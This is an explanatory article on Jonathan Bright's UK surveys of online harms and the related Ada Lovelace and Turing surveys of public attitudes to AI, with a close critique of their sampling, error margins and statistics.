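# Jonathan Bright's surveys of online harms and public attitudes to AI in the UK

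## The surveys, their authors and their samples

Jonathan Bright is a political scientist who led research on online safety and on AI in public services at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024 he and his colleagues published five reports that use surveys to study online harms, meaning harmful content or behaviour such as hate speech, misinformation, stalking or threats. The reports cover what UK adults encounter online, what worries them and how they protect themselves. The Turing and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that works on data and AI in society, also used the first survey for a study of public attitudes to AI, but Bright is not an author of that study.

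Bright came to the Turing from the University of Oxford, which gave him the title of Associate Professor in December 2020. In *Oxford academics achieve Associate Professor status* (2020), the Oxford Internet Institute described him as a specialist in computational approaches. At the Turing he was Head of Online Safety and Head of AI for Public Services, according to his speaker biography for MIT Technology Review, though the hosts of the UCL Uncovering Politics podcast episode *AI and Public Services* introduced him as Head of Public Services and AI Safety. His surveys came out of the Turing's Public Policy Programme, which Helen Margetts founded and directed from 2018 to 2025, according to her current employer, LSE (2026).

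The first survey began collecting responses in November 2022, while Parliament was still considering the Online Safety Bill. The bill became law in October 2023 as the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with harmful content and makes Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for enforcing those duties. Nobody outside the platforms knew how much harmful material people were seeing. *Tracking experiences of online harms and attitudes towards online safety interventions* (Enock, Johansson and colleagues, 2023) points out that the companies do not usually release that information. A survey can ask people directly, but their answers depend on what they remember and what they regard as harmful.

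OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork began. Interviewing continued into December, so some respondents presumably answered after the release, but the researchers treat the results as reflecting opinion before the surge of interest in generative AI. The survey is therefore a baseline for attitudes to AI, though it is now old.

### One questionnaire, two reports

The 2022 survey was mainly about AI. Respondents read a short definition of AI, answered some general questions about technology and their own computer skills, and then considered particular uses of AI. The survey covered 17 uses, from unlocking a phone by face to autonomous weapons, but the designers asked each person about only nine to keep the questionnaire to about 20 minutes. Everyone answered questions about phone unlocking, and roughly 2,000 people answered questions about each of the other 16 uses. Respondents then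 answered three general questions about governing, regulating and explaining AI.

Respondents reached the three questions on online harms only after that. One was about how much harmful content they had encountered on social media, and it separated witnessing (seeing content aimed at others or at no one in particular) from directly receiving (being its target). The other two were about what platforms should do about such content and what the government should do.

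The order of the questions could have affected the answers. Before reaching the questions on harms, respondents had spent a good while thinking about the benefits and dangers of new technologies. Just before those questions, they also read a preamble about some people's worries that social media platforms expose users to hate speech, false information, bullying and violence. Either could have made respondents more likely to remember a harm or ask for action. Since everyone met the questions in the same place, the data cannot show whether there was an effect or how large it was.

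Two reports came out of this questionnaire. Enock, Johansson, Bright and Margetts wrote the one on harms, which the Turing published in March 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the one on AI, *How do people feel about AI?*, in June. Margetts, Florence Enock and Miranda Cross of the Turing wrote it with five people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Patrick Sturgis and two colleagues from LSE's methodology department contributed. Bright is connected to the AI findings only through the shared questionnaire and respondents, so it would be a mistake to cite those findings as his.

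Bright's role in the four later surveys varied. He was first and corresponding author of *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024), which studies safety tools. These are platform features that users can apply themselves, such as blocking, reporting or changing the feed. He was second and corresponding author of *How do people protect themselves against online misinformation?* (Enock, Bright and colleagues, 2024). He was fourth of eight authors on *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* (Stevens, Enock and colleagues, 2024), with Francesca Stevens and Enock sharing the lead. He was third of four on *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024), which deals with deepfakes, meaning audio, images or video made or altered with AI to imitate a real person. Only Enock,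 Bright and Margetts are named on all five harms papers.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Recruitment | Territory | Subject | Written up by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2022 | 4,012 | Random probability panel (Kantar) | Great Britain | AI, with three questions on online harms | Enock and colleagues; Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute |
| Jan 2023 | 1,067 | Opt-in, through Qualtrics | UK | Safety tools | Bright and colleagues |
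| March 2023 | 1,993 | Opt-in, through Prolific | UK | Misinformation | Enock, Bright and colleagues |
| June 2023 | 1,992 | Opt-in, through Prolific | UK | Gender and online harms | Stevens and colleagues |
| May–June 2024 | 1,403 | Opt-in, through Prolific | UK | Deepfakes | Sippy and colleagues |

### What "nationally representative" means

The researchers describe all five samples as nationally representative. They use the phrase for two quite different procedures.

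For the 2022 survey, the research company Kantar used its Public Voice panel, a standing group of survey takers recruited by random sampling rather than open sign-up. The panel had 24,673 active adult members in Great Britain at the time. Kantar sorted them by sex, age, education and region, and took a systematic random sample from the sorted list to spread the selection evenly across those groups. It tried the questionnaire on 500 members before opening it to the rest of the sample and finally to a reserve.

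Some kinds of people still answer more readily than others, so Kantar weighted the responses, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population. In the tables published by Enock and colleagues, the 1,562 graduates in the sample count as about 1,407 after weighting, or 0.9 of a person each. The 284 people with no qualifications count as about 447, or nearly 1.6 each.

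Weights can also distort results for small groups. The harms report has 4,012 respondents and the AI report 4,010, because the researchers removed two people for the AI report. One was a 16-year-old who had been included in an adult survey by mistake. The other was the only respondent who gave their sex as "other", removed because that person's weight was very large. A comparison of the two reports' tables suggests that this respondent had counted as about eight people. That would not noticeably change the overall percentages in a sample of four thousand, but it could change those for a subgroup of a hundred.

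The other four surveys used opt-in panels, whose members signed themselves up to take surveys. Prolific is a website where people take part in studies for pay (the deepfakes survey paid £1.05 for about seven minutes). Its representative sample tool matches the sample to the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity. Bright and colleagues used population figures from 2020 to match respondents on the same traits through Qualtrics, a survey software company that also supplies respondents.

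"Representative" here means that the sample has about the right number of women, people in their sixties, Asian respondents and so on, but the women in it may still differ from women in general. With random recruitment, researchers know roughly what chance each person had of being picked, and people don't choose whether they are picked. With an opt-in panel, that chance is unknown, and it is zero for the great majority of adults, who have never joined one. Matching works only if the people who sign up answer in the same way as people of the same age, gender and ethnicity who don't, and researchers can't check this from the sample alone.

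The Prolific samples were not matched on education, and they heavily over-represented graduates. In the misinformation survey 55% of respondents had a degree, and in the deepfakes survey 55.7% did. The weighted figure for 2022, used here as an estimate for the population of Great Britain, is 35%. Kantar's panel also over-represented graduates, but its figure before weighting was 39%, only four points above that estimate, compared with about 20 points for the Prolific samples.

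A made-up example shows how much this can matter. If 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else have used some safety tool, the true figure in a population where 35% have degrees is 47%. A sample in which 55% have degrees would give 51%, even if ten times as many people were recruited in the same way.

Researchers can weight for education once they have measured it, but they have more trouble adjusting for whatever makes someone join a paid survey site, such as being comfortable online or spending a lot of time there. In surveys about online life, those traits are closely related to the subject. Bright and colleagues raise a similar point about their own sample, whose members scored high on digital literacy. They think the link between digital skill and the use of safety tools might be stronger among people with a wider range of skills.

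The opt-in results still have some value despite these limitations. Only one question allows a fairly direct comparison, whether people had ever witnessed harmful content, and 66% of the random panel said they had, compared with 67% of the Qualtrics sample a month or two later. This is reassuring for that question, but less so for questions about media literacy courses or spotting deepfakes, where education probably matters more.

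### How precise the percentages are

Even a perfect random sample gives a slightly different answer each time someone draws it. For simple random sampling, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the proportion who gave an answer and *n* is the number of people who answered. For the 66% of 4,012 people who had witnessed harmful content, this is 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34/4,012), or about 1.5 percentage points. The population figure is therefore likely to lie between 64.5% and 67.5%. For a single AI use, with about 2,000 answers, the margin is at most 2.2 points.

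Estimates for small groups are less precise. The 2022 sample had 90 Black respondents, of whom 76% had witnessed harmful content. The same formula gives a margin of about 9 points, so anything from 67% to 85% is plausible. Among White respondents the figure was 65%, with a margin of under 2 points. The 11-point gap between the groups has a margin of about 9 points, so its plausible range only just excludes zero.

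These margins don't account for weighting, which widens all of them. When some people's answers count for more than others', the result depends more heavily on fewer people, which has the same effect as a smaller sample. If weighting were equivalent to removing a third of the sample (an illustration, not Kantar's figure), the margin on the 66% would grow from 1.5 to 1.8 points. The margin on the 76% would reach nearly 11 points, and the gap between Black and White respondents would no longer be clearly different from zero.

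The two reports had practically the same respondents but handled ethnic comparisons differently. Enock and colleagues published a comparison and warned that the groups were too small for confident conclusions. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute left ethnic comparisons out, which looks safer. The later samples don't make such comparisons more reliable, since the misinformation survey had 61 Black respondents and the deepfakes survey had 47.

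For the opt-in surveys, the formula gives margins of between 2 and 3 points on the full samples. These are best read as minimums, because the formula assumes random selection and so leaves out the kind of error in the graduate example. That error could easily be larger than these margins.

### Who is missing

The 2022 survey did not cover Northern Ireland, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute accept that its findings do not extend to the whole UK. The omission hardly affects the headline percentages, because Northern Ireland has about 3% of the UK's population. Even if opinion there differed by 20 points, the UK figure would move by little more than half a point. But the survey provides no evidence about Northern Ireland itself, where the Online Safety Act also applies. The four later surveys covered the whole UK, but a proportional sample of 2,000 would include fewer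 than 60 people from Northern Ireland, and the researchers did not match on region.

Kantar interviewed 253 respondents by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred the phone. They made up 6% of the sample and about 9% after weighting. The researchers still doubt that they reached the people most cut off from digital life, or those with very little free time. The other four surveys ran entirely online, so they could not reach people who are offline.

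The effect of leaving out people who are offline depends on the question. Someone who never goes online has not witnessed harmful content there, so leaving such people out raises the exposure figures a little, and the online surveys describe internet users. The omission is a bigger problem for questions about AI. People with no internet connection may never see a targeted advert, but an AI system could still help to decide their benefits claims or read their cancer scans, and these surveys are least likely to have collected their opinions.

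## What people meet online and how they protect themselves

In the 2022 survey, 66% of respondents said they had witnessed content they considered harmful on social media, and 29% said they had directly received some. Younger people were much more likely to report both. Enock and colleagues found that 85% of 18- to 24-year-olds and 87% of 25- to 34-year-olds had witnessed harmful content, compared with 47% of people aged 65 to 74 and 27% of people over 75. The share who had directly received it fell from 45% in the youngest group to 11% in the oldest.

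Some of this age gap probably comes from how much people use social media. Younger adults spend more time online and have more accounts, and the percentages include people who rarely look at social media and so had little chance of seeing anything harmful. The researchers mention this explanation but leave it open. Younger people may also see different things, or be quicker to call something harmful.

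### What the broad question measures

Respondents decided for themselves what was harmful, and the question set no time limit. The 66% can therefore include both someone who saw one faked photograph in 2015 and someone who sees racist abuse every day. Most adults in Great Britain think they have come across something harmful on social media at some point, but the figure doesn't measure how much harmful material there is, which kinds people see most, or whether the amount is rising.

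The answer options included a rough scale of frequency, from "very rarely" to "many times", but Enock and colleagues report the results inconsistently. In their key findings, they say that 23% of those who had witnessed harmful content had done so many times, which would be about 15% of all respondents. In their discussion, they say that almost one in four of all respondents had. The second reading fits more of the report, but confirming it would require the underlying data. On either reading, people who have seen harmful content many times are a minority even among 18- to 24-year-olds (about 35% on the first reading, 41% on the second).

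The wording of a question also makes a large difference. An earlier Ofcom survey, which Enock and colleagues cite, found that 62% of UK internet users had encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour in the past four weeks. In the 2022 survey, only 66% had ever encountered it, which is so close to the four-week figure that the two surveys must have measured different things. Ofcom asked internet users about anything online, while the 2022 survey covered all adults and only social media.

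In the misinformation survey of March 2023, 38% said they had witnessed misinformation on social media many times, 40% occasionally and 11% very rarely, a total of 89%. *How do people protect themselves against online misinformation?* gives a headline figure of 94%, but that seems to count everyone who did not answer "never", including people who were unsure. Even 89% is well above the 66% from the 2022 question on harmful content, although the preamble to that question gave false information as an example. The difference between the panels could explain part of the gap, but random and opt-in panels gave almost the same answer to the broad question. More likely, people remember more when a question names something specific, or they see plenty of misinformation without thinking of it as harmful.

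People also have their own ideas about what misinformation is. In the same survey, 72% thought mainstream news organisations intend to mislead the public at least somewhat, so some respondents may have counted accurate news reports as misinformation.

Each of the Turing surveys was run only once, so none of them can show whether exposure is changing. Ofcom's *Experiences of using online services* (2024) is more useful for that because it presents the Online Experiences Tracker, a twice-yearly survey of more than 7,000 UK internet users. The tracker's ninth wave came out in April 2026. Its results aren't directly comparable with the 66%, because they leave out people who are offline. Comparing waves also takes some care, because Ofcom withdrew the third after finding questionnaire errors that affected the questions on harmful content, and since 2025 it has surveyed only adults, where earlier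 waves included teenagers from the age of 13. People's opportunities to encounter harmful content are probably growing, since they are spending more time online. Ofcom's *Online Nations Report 2025* (2026) reports that UK adults spend an average of four and a half hours a day online, ten minutes more than a year earlier.

### Fifteen harms and their targets

The June 2023 survey avoided some of these problems by naming 15 harms, defining each one and asking whether people had seen it in the past year. Respondents had to spend at least 45 seconds on the definitions before continuing. Stevens and colleagues then asked anyone who had seen a harm how often they had witnessed it and how often they had been its target.

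Misinformation was the most common harm, and more than 80% of both men and women had seen it. Trolling, or posting things to provoke or upset people, came next at a little over 60%. Image-based sexual abuse, such as sharing intimate pictures without consent, was among the least common, and about 8% had seen it. Men and women had seen a similar amount overall, though 27% of women had seen content about eating disorders, compared with 15% of men. Men and women differed more clearly in whether they had been targets, as this selection of six harms shows.

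| Harm | Women who had seen it | Men who had seen it | Women targeted at least once | Men targeted at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 53.0% | 48.0% | 13.0% | 5.0% |
| Cyberstalking | 11.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted sexual images) | 8.7% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Hate speech | 56.9% | 62.3% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| Trolling | 62.3% | 63.4% | 10.9% | 22.4% |
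| Threats of physical violence | 26.8% | 34.8% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

A single question about harmful content would have hidden most of these differences, because they run in opposite directions. Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* similarly found that 76% of men and 78% of women had encountered online hate, but that 61% of women and 53% of men had encountered sexist content.

Some of the differences in the table are better supported than others. The researchers tested each of the 15 harms separately and accepted any result that would come up by chance less than 5% of the time. With 15 tests, one such result could easily turn up when there is no real difference. Dividing the 5% by 15 is a common and rather strict way to allow for this. The results for misogyny, cyberflashing, hate speech and trolling pass that stricter test, but those for cyberstalking and physical threats don't. The cyberstalking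 figures come from only about 34 women and 17 men.

The figures also miss some older cases. Anyone who had not seen a harm in the past year skipped the follow-up questions, and the researchers counted them as never having been a target. A woman whose stalking ended in 2019 could therefore be recorded as never having been stalked.

Women were more afraid than men of receiving each of the 15 harms, including those that men received more often. Stevens and colleagues suggest that the harms aimed at women may be more threatening, or that frightened women take more precautions and so receive fewer harms. Women may also be more willing to admit to fear in a survey.

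Women were also less comfortable than men expressing political opinions online (23% compared with 40%). The figures for challenging content they disagreed with were almost the same as these. But men and women were equally comfortable sharing photos of themselves (23% of each), so the gap seems to be more about opinions and arguments than about being visible online. 59% of women and 41% of men said their fears made them less likely to share opinions.

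This might also help explain why men were trolled more often. If men post more political opinions, they give trolls more to respond to. This is only a guess, because the survey didn't measure how much people post. But without that information, the lower figure for women doesn't show that they would still be trolled less than men if they spoke as freely.

### Odds and likelihood

Stevens and colleagues write that women were 117% more likely than men to fear receiving hate speech. The shares were 42.1% of women and 25.1% of men, and 42.1 is only 68% more than 25.1. The larger number comes from comparing odds. The odds of something are the share of people to whom it applies divided by the share to whom it doesn't:

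- Women: 0.421 / 0.579 = 0.727
- Men: 0.251 / 0.749 = 0.335
- Odds ratio: 0.727 / 0.335 = 2.17

An odds ratio of 2.17 means that the odds were 117% higher. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers used logistic regression, which normally produces odds ratios, and their calculation is correct. But the phrase "more likely" is misleading, because most readers will take it to compare shares of people.

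An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two groups' shares when an experience is rare, but the two can differ greatly when it is common. The share of women who had been targets of cyberflashing was 2.3 times the share of men, and the odds ratio was also 2.3. The same paper says women were "94% more likely" than men to have made an account private, but that figure compares odds. The shares were 88.9% of women and 80.5% of men, so the women's share was only about 10% higher.

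The papers on safety tools, misinformation and deepfakes all describe some regression results as a percentage "more likely". Those figures refer to odds, so the plain percentages of respondents in each group are a better guide to the size of the difference.

### Deepfakes and false memories

In the mid-2024 deepfakes survey, 50.2% of respondents said they had encountered a deepfake of a celebrity, and 34.1% one of a politician. Fewer reported encountering the more harmful kinds, with 18.8% reporting deepfake pornography and 9% reporting deepfakes used for fraud.

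These answers can be wrong in both directions. Some people will have seen a deepfake without noticing, and only 17.4% were confident that they could spot one. Others will say they have seen a deepfake that only sounds familiar. Sippy and colleagues tried to measure this second error for political deepfakes, using a method that the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow had applied to fake news in the 2016 US election.

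The researchers showed respondents descriptions of 11 deepfakes and asked which ones they had come across. Six had really circulated, such as an image of Rishi Sunak pouring a substandard pint. The other five were placebos the researchers had invented, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine, so anyone who said they had seen one was mistaken.

On average, 9.1% of respondents said they had seen each real deepfake, and 3.5% said they had seen each invented one. If people falsely remember seeing real deepfakes as often as invented ones, nearly four in ten of the "yes" answers about real deepfakes were probably wrong. Subtracting those answers leaves 5.6%, which the paper gives as 5.7%, presumably because the researchers subtracted before rounding.

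Only people who haven't seen an item can falsely remember it, so the true share *t* satisfies *t* + 0.035(1 − *t*) = 0.091. This gives 5.8%, so simple subtraction, which gives 5.6%, is close enough.

The researchers describe the 5.7% as the share of respondents who had been exposed to political deepfakes, but it is the average share who had seen each of six items. Based on these averages, the share who saw at least one could be anywhere from about 6%, if the same people saw all six, to about 34%, if entirely different people saw each one.

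The method also works only if the invented items are about as believable as the real ones. Some of the real ones were more believable because they had made the news. A person who heard a report about the fake audio of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, might say yes without ever having come across the clip. On the other hand, subtraction doesn't correct for people who saw a deepfake and forgot it.

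The other four surveys had no placebo items. This matters little for the broad question, since a false recall rate of 3.5% would lower the 66% only to about 65%. It matters much more for rare harms. Only 1.8% of men said they had been targets of cyberstalking, and a 3.5% error rate could produce that figure without any real cases. People are presumably less likely to falsely recall being cyberstalked than to misremember a headline, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

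Concern about deepfakes was far higher than exposure to them. Of the respondents, 90.4% were very or somewhat concerned about their spread, and 87.4% were concerned about their effect on elections. This gap may be reasonable, because people can worry about things that happen to others. The greatest concern was about child sexual abuse material (94.3%), which very few respondents would have seen. Respondents were less worried for themselves, with 60.7% at least somewhat afraid of being targeted by a deepfake scam and 26.1% by deepfake pornography. The high concern may also partly reflect how easy it is to tick "somewhat concerned", and respondents had just answered a question that implied there was something to be concerned about. The exposure figures are more than two years old and are probably too low by now.

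### Blocking, reporting and changing the feed

The safety tools survey of January 2023 covered seven tools. Some, like blocking and reporting, are mostly useful after something has gone wrong. Others can make that less likely, for instance by limiting who can reply to a post or switching off the algorithm that chooses what appears in the feed. The percentages below come from the counts Bright and colleagues published.

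| Tool | Had heard of it | Had used it, of those who had heard of it | Had used it, of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 92% | 83% | 76% |
| Unfollowing | 91% | 87% | 79% |
| Reporting | 86% | 62% | 53% |
| Limiting who can respond | 64% | 72% | 46% |
| Adjusting the feed algorithm | 54% | 81% | 44% |
| Hiding likes and replies | 44% | 69% | 31% |
| Switching off the feed algorithm | 31% | 81% | 25% |

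The researchers write that about 40% of people knew they could switch off the feed algorithm, but the figure in their table is 31% (330 out of 1,067). Another 11% were not sure, and the higher figure seems to include them. The same thing happened with hiding likes and replies, where the figure is 53% in the text but 44% in the table, with another 9% not sure.

Most people who know about a tool have tried it at least once, so lack of awareness seems to be the main obstacle to using the less familiar ones. But people who have heard of an obscure setting may have gone looking for it, so telling everyone else about it might not lead 81% of them to use it.

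Unlike the other measures, reporting is something nearly everyone has heard of but many have never done. Only 18% of those who had reported something were always satisfied with the outcome, compared with more than 60% for blocking and unfollowing. "Always" is a demanding standard, but satisfaction was also low in the misinformation survey, which used a simpler question. Of the 37% who had reported misinformation, 15% were satisfied with the outcome, and 62% said that, as far as they knew, nothing had happened.

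The difference from blocking makes sense because a block takes effect as soon as the user presses the button, whereas a report works only if the platform agrees that the content breaks its rules. Some of the dissatisfied people will have reported things that broke no rule. The surveys can't show how often platforms made the wrong decision, but fewer people would presumably feel ignored if platforms explained their decisions.

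Bright and colleagues also asked respondents whether a platform had ever removed their content. About 26% said yes, 48% of those had appealed, and 30% of those who appealed were satisfied with the response. The researchers conclude that people who appeal are generally happier than people who report, but warn that only 278 people had been through an appeal. That figure looks like the number who had content removed, since 26% of the 1,067 respondents is 277. This would mean that about 133 people appealed and about 40 were satisfied. The margin of error on the 30% would then be about 8 percentage points, which makes the comparison weaker than the paper suggests.

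Very few people prepare themselves to deal with misinformation. In the misinformation survey, 3% had taken a media literacy course, which teaches people how to judge what they see and read, and 7% had used self-help resources such as a fact-checking tip line. Another 5% had played an "inoculation game", which teaches players the tricks used to spread false information. The 5% figure may be too high for the population, because the most common reason players gave for taking part was that the game was part of another study on Prolific. Among people who had not taken a media literacy course and did not plan to, about half thought they wouldn't learn much from one.

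Bright and colleagues think people learn to use safety tools "the hard way", after something bad has happened to them. People who had directly received harmful content had about twice the odds of having blocked someone, and 2.4 times the odds of having reported something, compared with people who had not directly received any. These figures allow for differences in age, gender, education, politics, digital skills, concern about harm and time spent on social media.

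It is plausible that harm leads people to use the tools, but the survey recorded only whether people had ever met harmful content and whether they had ever used each tool, not which came first. Someone might have limited replies to their posts years before they received any abuse. People who often get into arguments online might also both receive more abuse and block more people. The adjustment for social media use would not remove that effect, because it only separates people who spend more than an hour a day on social media from those who spend less. For reporting, the link is partly built into the question, because people can hardly report harmful content they haven't come across. To find out whether harm leads people to use the tools, researchers would have to survey the same people several times and see whether those who had a bad experience between two rounds were more likely to start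 using a tool afterwards.

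## The benefits and concerns people see in AI

In a 2022 government survey, only 13% of people in Britain said they could give a full explanation of AI. If a survey asks people what they think of "AI", some will have a cancer scan in mind and others a killer robot, and the results won't show which. In their own 2022 survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute instead asked about 17 specific uses. Some were matters of current policy, such as police use of facial recognition. Others were everyday products that people may not think of as AI, such as smart speakers.

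Since the questionnaire predates ChatGPT, none of the 17 uses is a general-purpose chatbot. The closest is a virtual healthcare assistant that answers questions about symptoms and appointments.

### How respondents rated each use

Each respondent rated nine of the 17 uses, which fell into seven groups. Of the three uses of facial recognition, respondents rated phone unlocking and then either border control or policing. They also rated two of the four uses of robotics and one use from each of the other five groups.

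Nobody rated both cancer detection and loan assessment, for example, because those two formed a pair, so the data can't show whether the people who welcome AI in cancer scans also object to it in lending. The design also halved already small groups, so only about 45 of the 90 Black respondents would have rated police facial recognition.

Respondents read a short description of each use of AI and said whether they had heard of it before. Awareness was highest for phone unlocking (93%), driverless cars (92%) and robotic vacuum cleaners (89%). Only 19% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, and about a third had heard of AI that assesses job applications, loan applications or cancer scans. People can see a phone recognising their face, but they may never find out that software helped to decide their benefits claim. This also makes it hard to interpret the 11% who said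 they had personal experience of AI in welfare decisions.

Many ratings therefore depended on a description respondents had only just read. Although 88% thought AI for detecting cancer risk would be beneficial, only 34% had heard of it, so at least 54% approved of something they couldn't say they had heard of. The wording of the descriptions may have mattered a lot. Respondents read that the cancer technology gives a doctor a prediction, but that many welfare applications go forward only after the computer has marked them as eligible. They might have rated the welfare technology better if they had read that an official checked every refusal.

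Almost as many people saw facial recognition at border control (87%) and in policing (86%) as beneficial as said the same of cancer detection. Most people saw 11 of the 17 uses as beneficial. Driverless cars and autonomous weapons caused the most concern, with 72% and 71% of respondents somewhat or very concerned. More than half were also concerned about targeted advertising for products and for political parties, AI in recruitment, and virtual healthcare assistants.

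### The net benefit score

Since people could see a use as both beneficial and concerning, the researchers combined the two answers into a net benefit score. They coded each answer from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very") and subtracted concern from benefit, so that scores could run from −3 to +3. For example:

- Very beneficial (3) and somewhat concerned (2): 3 − 2 = +1
- Very beneficial (3) and very concerned (3): 3 − 3 = 0
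- Not at all beneficial (0) and not at all concerned (0): 0 − 0 = 0

They then averaged the scores for each use. Benefit outweighed concern for 10 of the 17 uses, with averages from 0.21 to 1.58, the highest being for cancer detection. Concern outweighed benefit for five, with averages from −0.43 to −0.73. The other two, welfare eligibility and virtual healthcare assistants, both scored 0.04, which the researchers treated as level. The negative averages were all within one point of zero, so they don't suggest that the public flatly rejects any of the uses.

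A score near zero is hard to interpret. It could come from people who see large benefits and also have large concerns, from people who don't much care, or from half the public loving a use that the other half hates. These groups would probably react very differently if the government introduced the technology. One step of concern also cancels exactly one step of benefit in the score, although someone might reasonably think that a small risk of a wrongful arrest matters more than a large saving of police time. Anyone who answered "don't know" to either question has no score.

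The government's tracker survey shows how much the method affects the results. In its third wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, respondents had to choose between pairs of AI uses. They favoured cancer detection, as in the 2022 survey, but were averse to AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, which had scored positively in 2022. The results are compatible, because people may accept a use when they rate it on its own and still prefer almost any other use when they have to choose.

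### What people hope for and fear

Respondents also chose specific benefits and concerns from lists the researchers had written for each use of AI. The table shows the most common choices and the net benefit score.

| Use | Most common benefit | Most common concern | Which was greater overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk from a scan | Earlier detection (82%) | Doctors rely on it too much (56%) | Benefit |
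| Loan repayment risk | Faster and easier (52%) | Ignores individual circumstances (52%) | Benefit |
| Welfare eligibility | Faster and easier (43%) | Ignores individual circumstances (55%) | Level |
| Job eligibility | Faster and easier (49%) | Recruiters rely on it too much (64%) | Concern |
| Facial recognition: phones | Faster (61%) | Hard for some to use (41%) | Benefit |
| Facial recognition: borders | Faster (70%) | Job cuts; unclear who is responsible for mistakes (47% each) | Benefit |
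| Facial recognition: policing | Faster and easier (77%) | False accusations (54%) | Benefit |
| Smart speakers | Accessibility (71%) | Sharing of personal data (57%) | Benefit |
| Virtual healthcare assistants | Accessibility (53%) | Hard for some to use (64%) | Level |
| Robotic vacuum cleaners | Accessibility (84%) | Unreliable (45%) | Benefit |
| Robotic care assistants | Faster and easier (47%) | Loss of human contact (78%) | Benefit |
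| Driverless cars | Accessibility (63%) | Unreliable (62%) | Concern |
| Autonomous weapons | Saving soldiers' lives (54%) | Military relies on them too much (54%) | Concern |
| Adverts for products | More relevant adverts (53%) | Invasion of privacy (69%) | Concern |
| Adverts for political parties | Easier to find information (35%) | Invasion of privacy (51%) | Concern |
| Climate simulations | Faster prediction; wider coverage (64% each) | Some regions benefit less (36%) | Benefit |
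| Virtual reality in education | Better education (66%) | Unequal access (51%) | Benefit |

Many people who ticked benefits must also have ticked concerns. For cancer detection, 82% chose earlier detection as a benefit and 56% feared that doctors would rely on the technology too much. These percentages add up to 138, so at least 38% of respondents must have chosen both. By the same arithmetic, at least 31% thought facial recognition would help the police find people faster and also worried that it would lead to false accusations. At least 25% expected driverless cars to help people who have difficulty driving but also to be unreliable.

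Selecting a concern from a list doesn't show how much it matters to someone. When asked about care robots, 78% of respondents thought patients would miss out on human contact, the highest figure for any concern in the survey, but respondents still saw the robots as more beneficial than concerning overall. The lists also differed between uses, which limits comparisons. For instance, respondents could choose overreliance for cancer detection and recruitment, but not for driverless cars or care robots.

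### Whether concern comes from ignorance

The researchers ran a separate regression for each of the 17 uses of AI to see which characteristics went with higher or lower net benefit scores. Each regression estimated how the score changed with one characteristic, such as awareness or education, while holding nine others constant.

People who had heard of a use of AI gave it a higher score in seven cases, including cancer detection, care robots and autonomous weapons, but they gave targeted advertising a lower score, whether the adverts were for products or for political parties. The seven cases fit the idea that concern comes from ignorance, but the advertising results do not. One possible reason for the difference is that people hear about AI for cancer detection through news of medical advances, whereas they know about targeted adverts from seeing the same product advertised on many websites.

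The results for education don't fit the idea well either. Graduates tended to give most uses lower scores than non-graduates did, although several of the differences were not statistically significant. They gave autonomous weapons a higher score. Graduates were less positive about facial recognition, as were people who felt well informed about new technology.

Comfort with technology was the only factor associated with higher scores for all 17 uses. The researchers measured comfort partly by asking whether new technologies improve the quality of life and make society better. People who think so will tend to like particular technologies too, so this association is less informative than it sounds.

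Some of the smaller results may be flukes. With 10 characteristics and 17 uses, there were 170 estimates, and eight or nine would look significant by chance if there were no real relationships. The regressions also can't establish cause and effect. People who already like technology may read more about it, in which case telling others about care robots wouldn't necessarily make them more positive. "Awareness" also only meant having heard of something, not necessarily understanding it.

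The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, based on a survey of 3,727 UK adults in mid-2025, found that even people with good personal experiences of AI were concerned about its effects on society.

### What had changed by late 2024

The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute ran a second survey of 3,513 people in October and November 2024 and published the results in 2025. Bright is not an author of this report either. Every respondent rated eight uses of AI, six of them repeated from 2022. The researchers surveyed extra people who were Black or Asian, had low incomes or had few digital skills, then weighted these groups back to their share of the population.

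| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detection: beneficial | 88% | 86% |
| Cancer detection: net benefit score | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Police facial recognition: beneficial | 86% | 91% |
| Police facial recognition: net benefit score | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Welfare eligibility: concerned | 44% | 59% |
| Driverless cars: concerned | 72% | 75% |

People saw about as much benefit as before, but concern rose for all six uses of AI covered by both surveys. The score for care robots fell from positive to −0.07. The score for welfare eligibility fell from level to negative, although the second report describes the 2022 score as positive in one place and negative in another.

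The rise in concern about welfare is far too large to come from sampling error, which is less than 3 points for that comparison. Some of the other changes are less certain. If we assume, for illustration, that people's scores typically differ from the average by about 1.5 points, the margin of error on a change in net benefit is about 0.08. The fall for cancer detection is well outside that margin, but the fall for police facial recognition is within it.

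The two surveys also differed in ways that the margin of error doesn't account for. The second one included Northern Ireland, which is too small to have changed any figure much. The switch from Kantar's panel to one run by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) is a bigger problem. Both recruit at random, but different people may join and stay on each panel. The mix of questions changed too. In 2022, people rated welfare decisions in a survey that also included phone unlocking and perhaps robotic vacuum cleaners, while in 2024 all the uses were more serious or less familiar.

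The lists of specific benefits and concerns give another reason to be cautious when comparing the surveys. The proportion of people worried that police facial recognition would gather personal data and share it with third parties rose from 38% to 56%. But the proportion who thought it would help the police find people faster also rose, from 77% to 89%, and people ticked several other benefits more often. Some of the increase in concern may therefore come from respondents ticking more boxes in general. The researchers call the comparisons indicative rather than conclusive. Concern about AI in welfare decisions very probably grew, but the exact size of the increase, 15 points, is uncertain.

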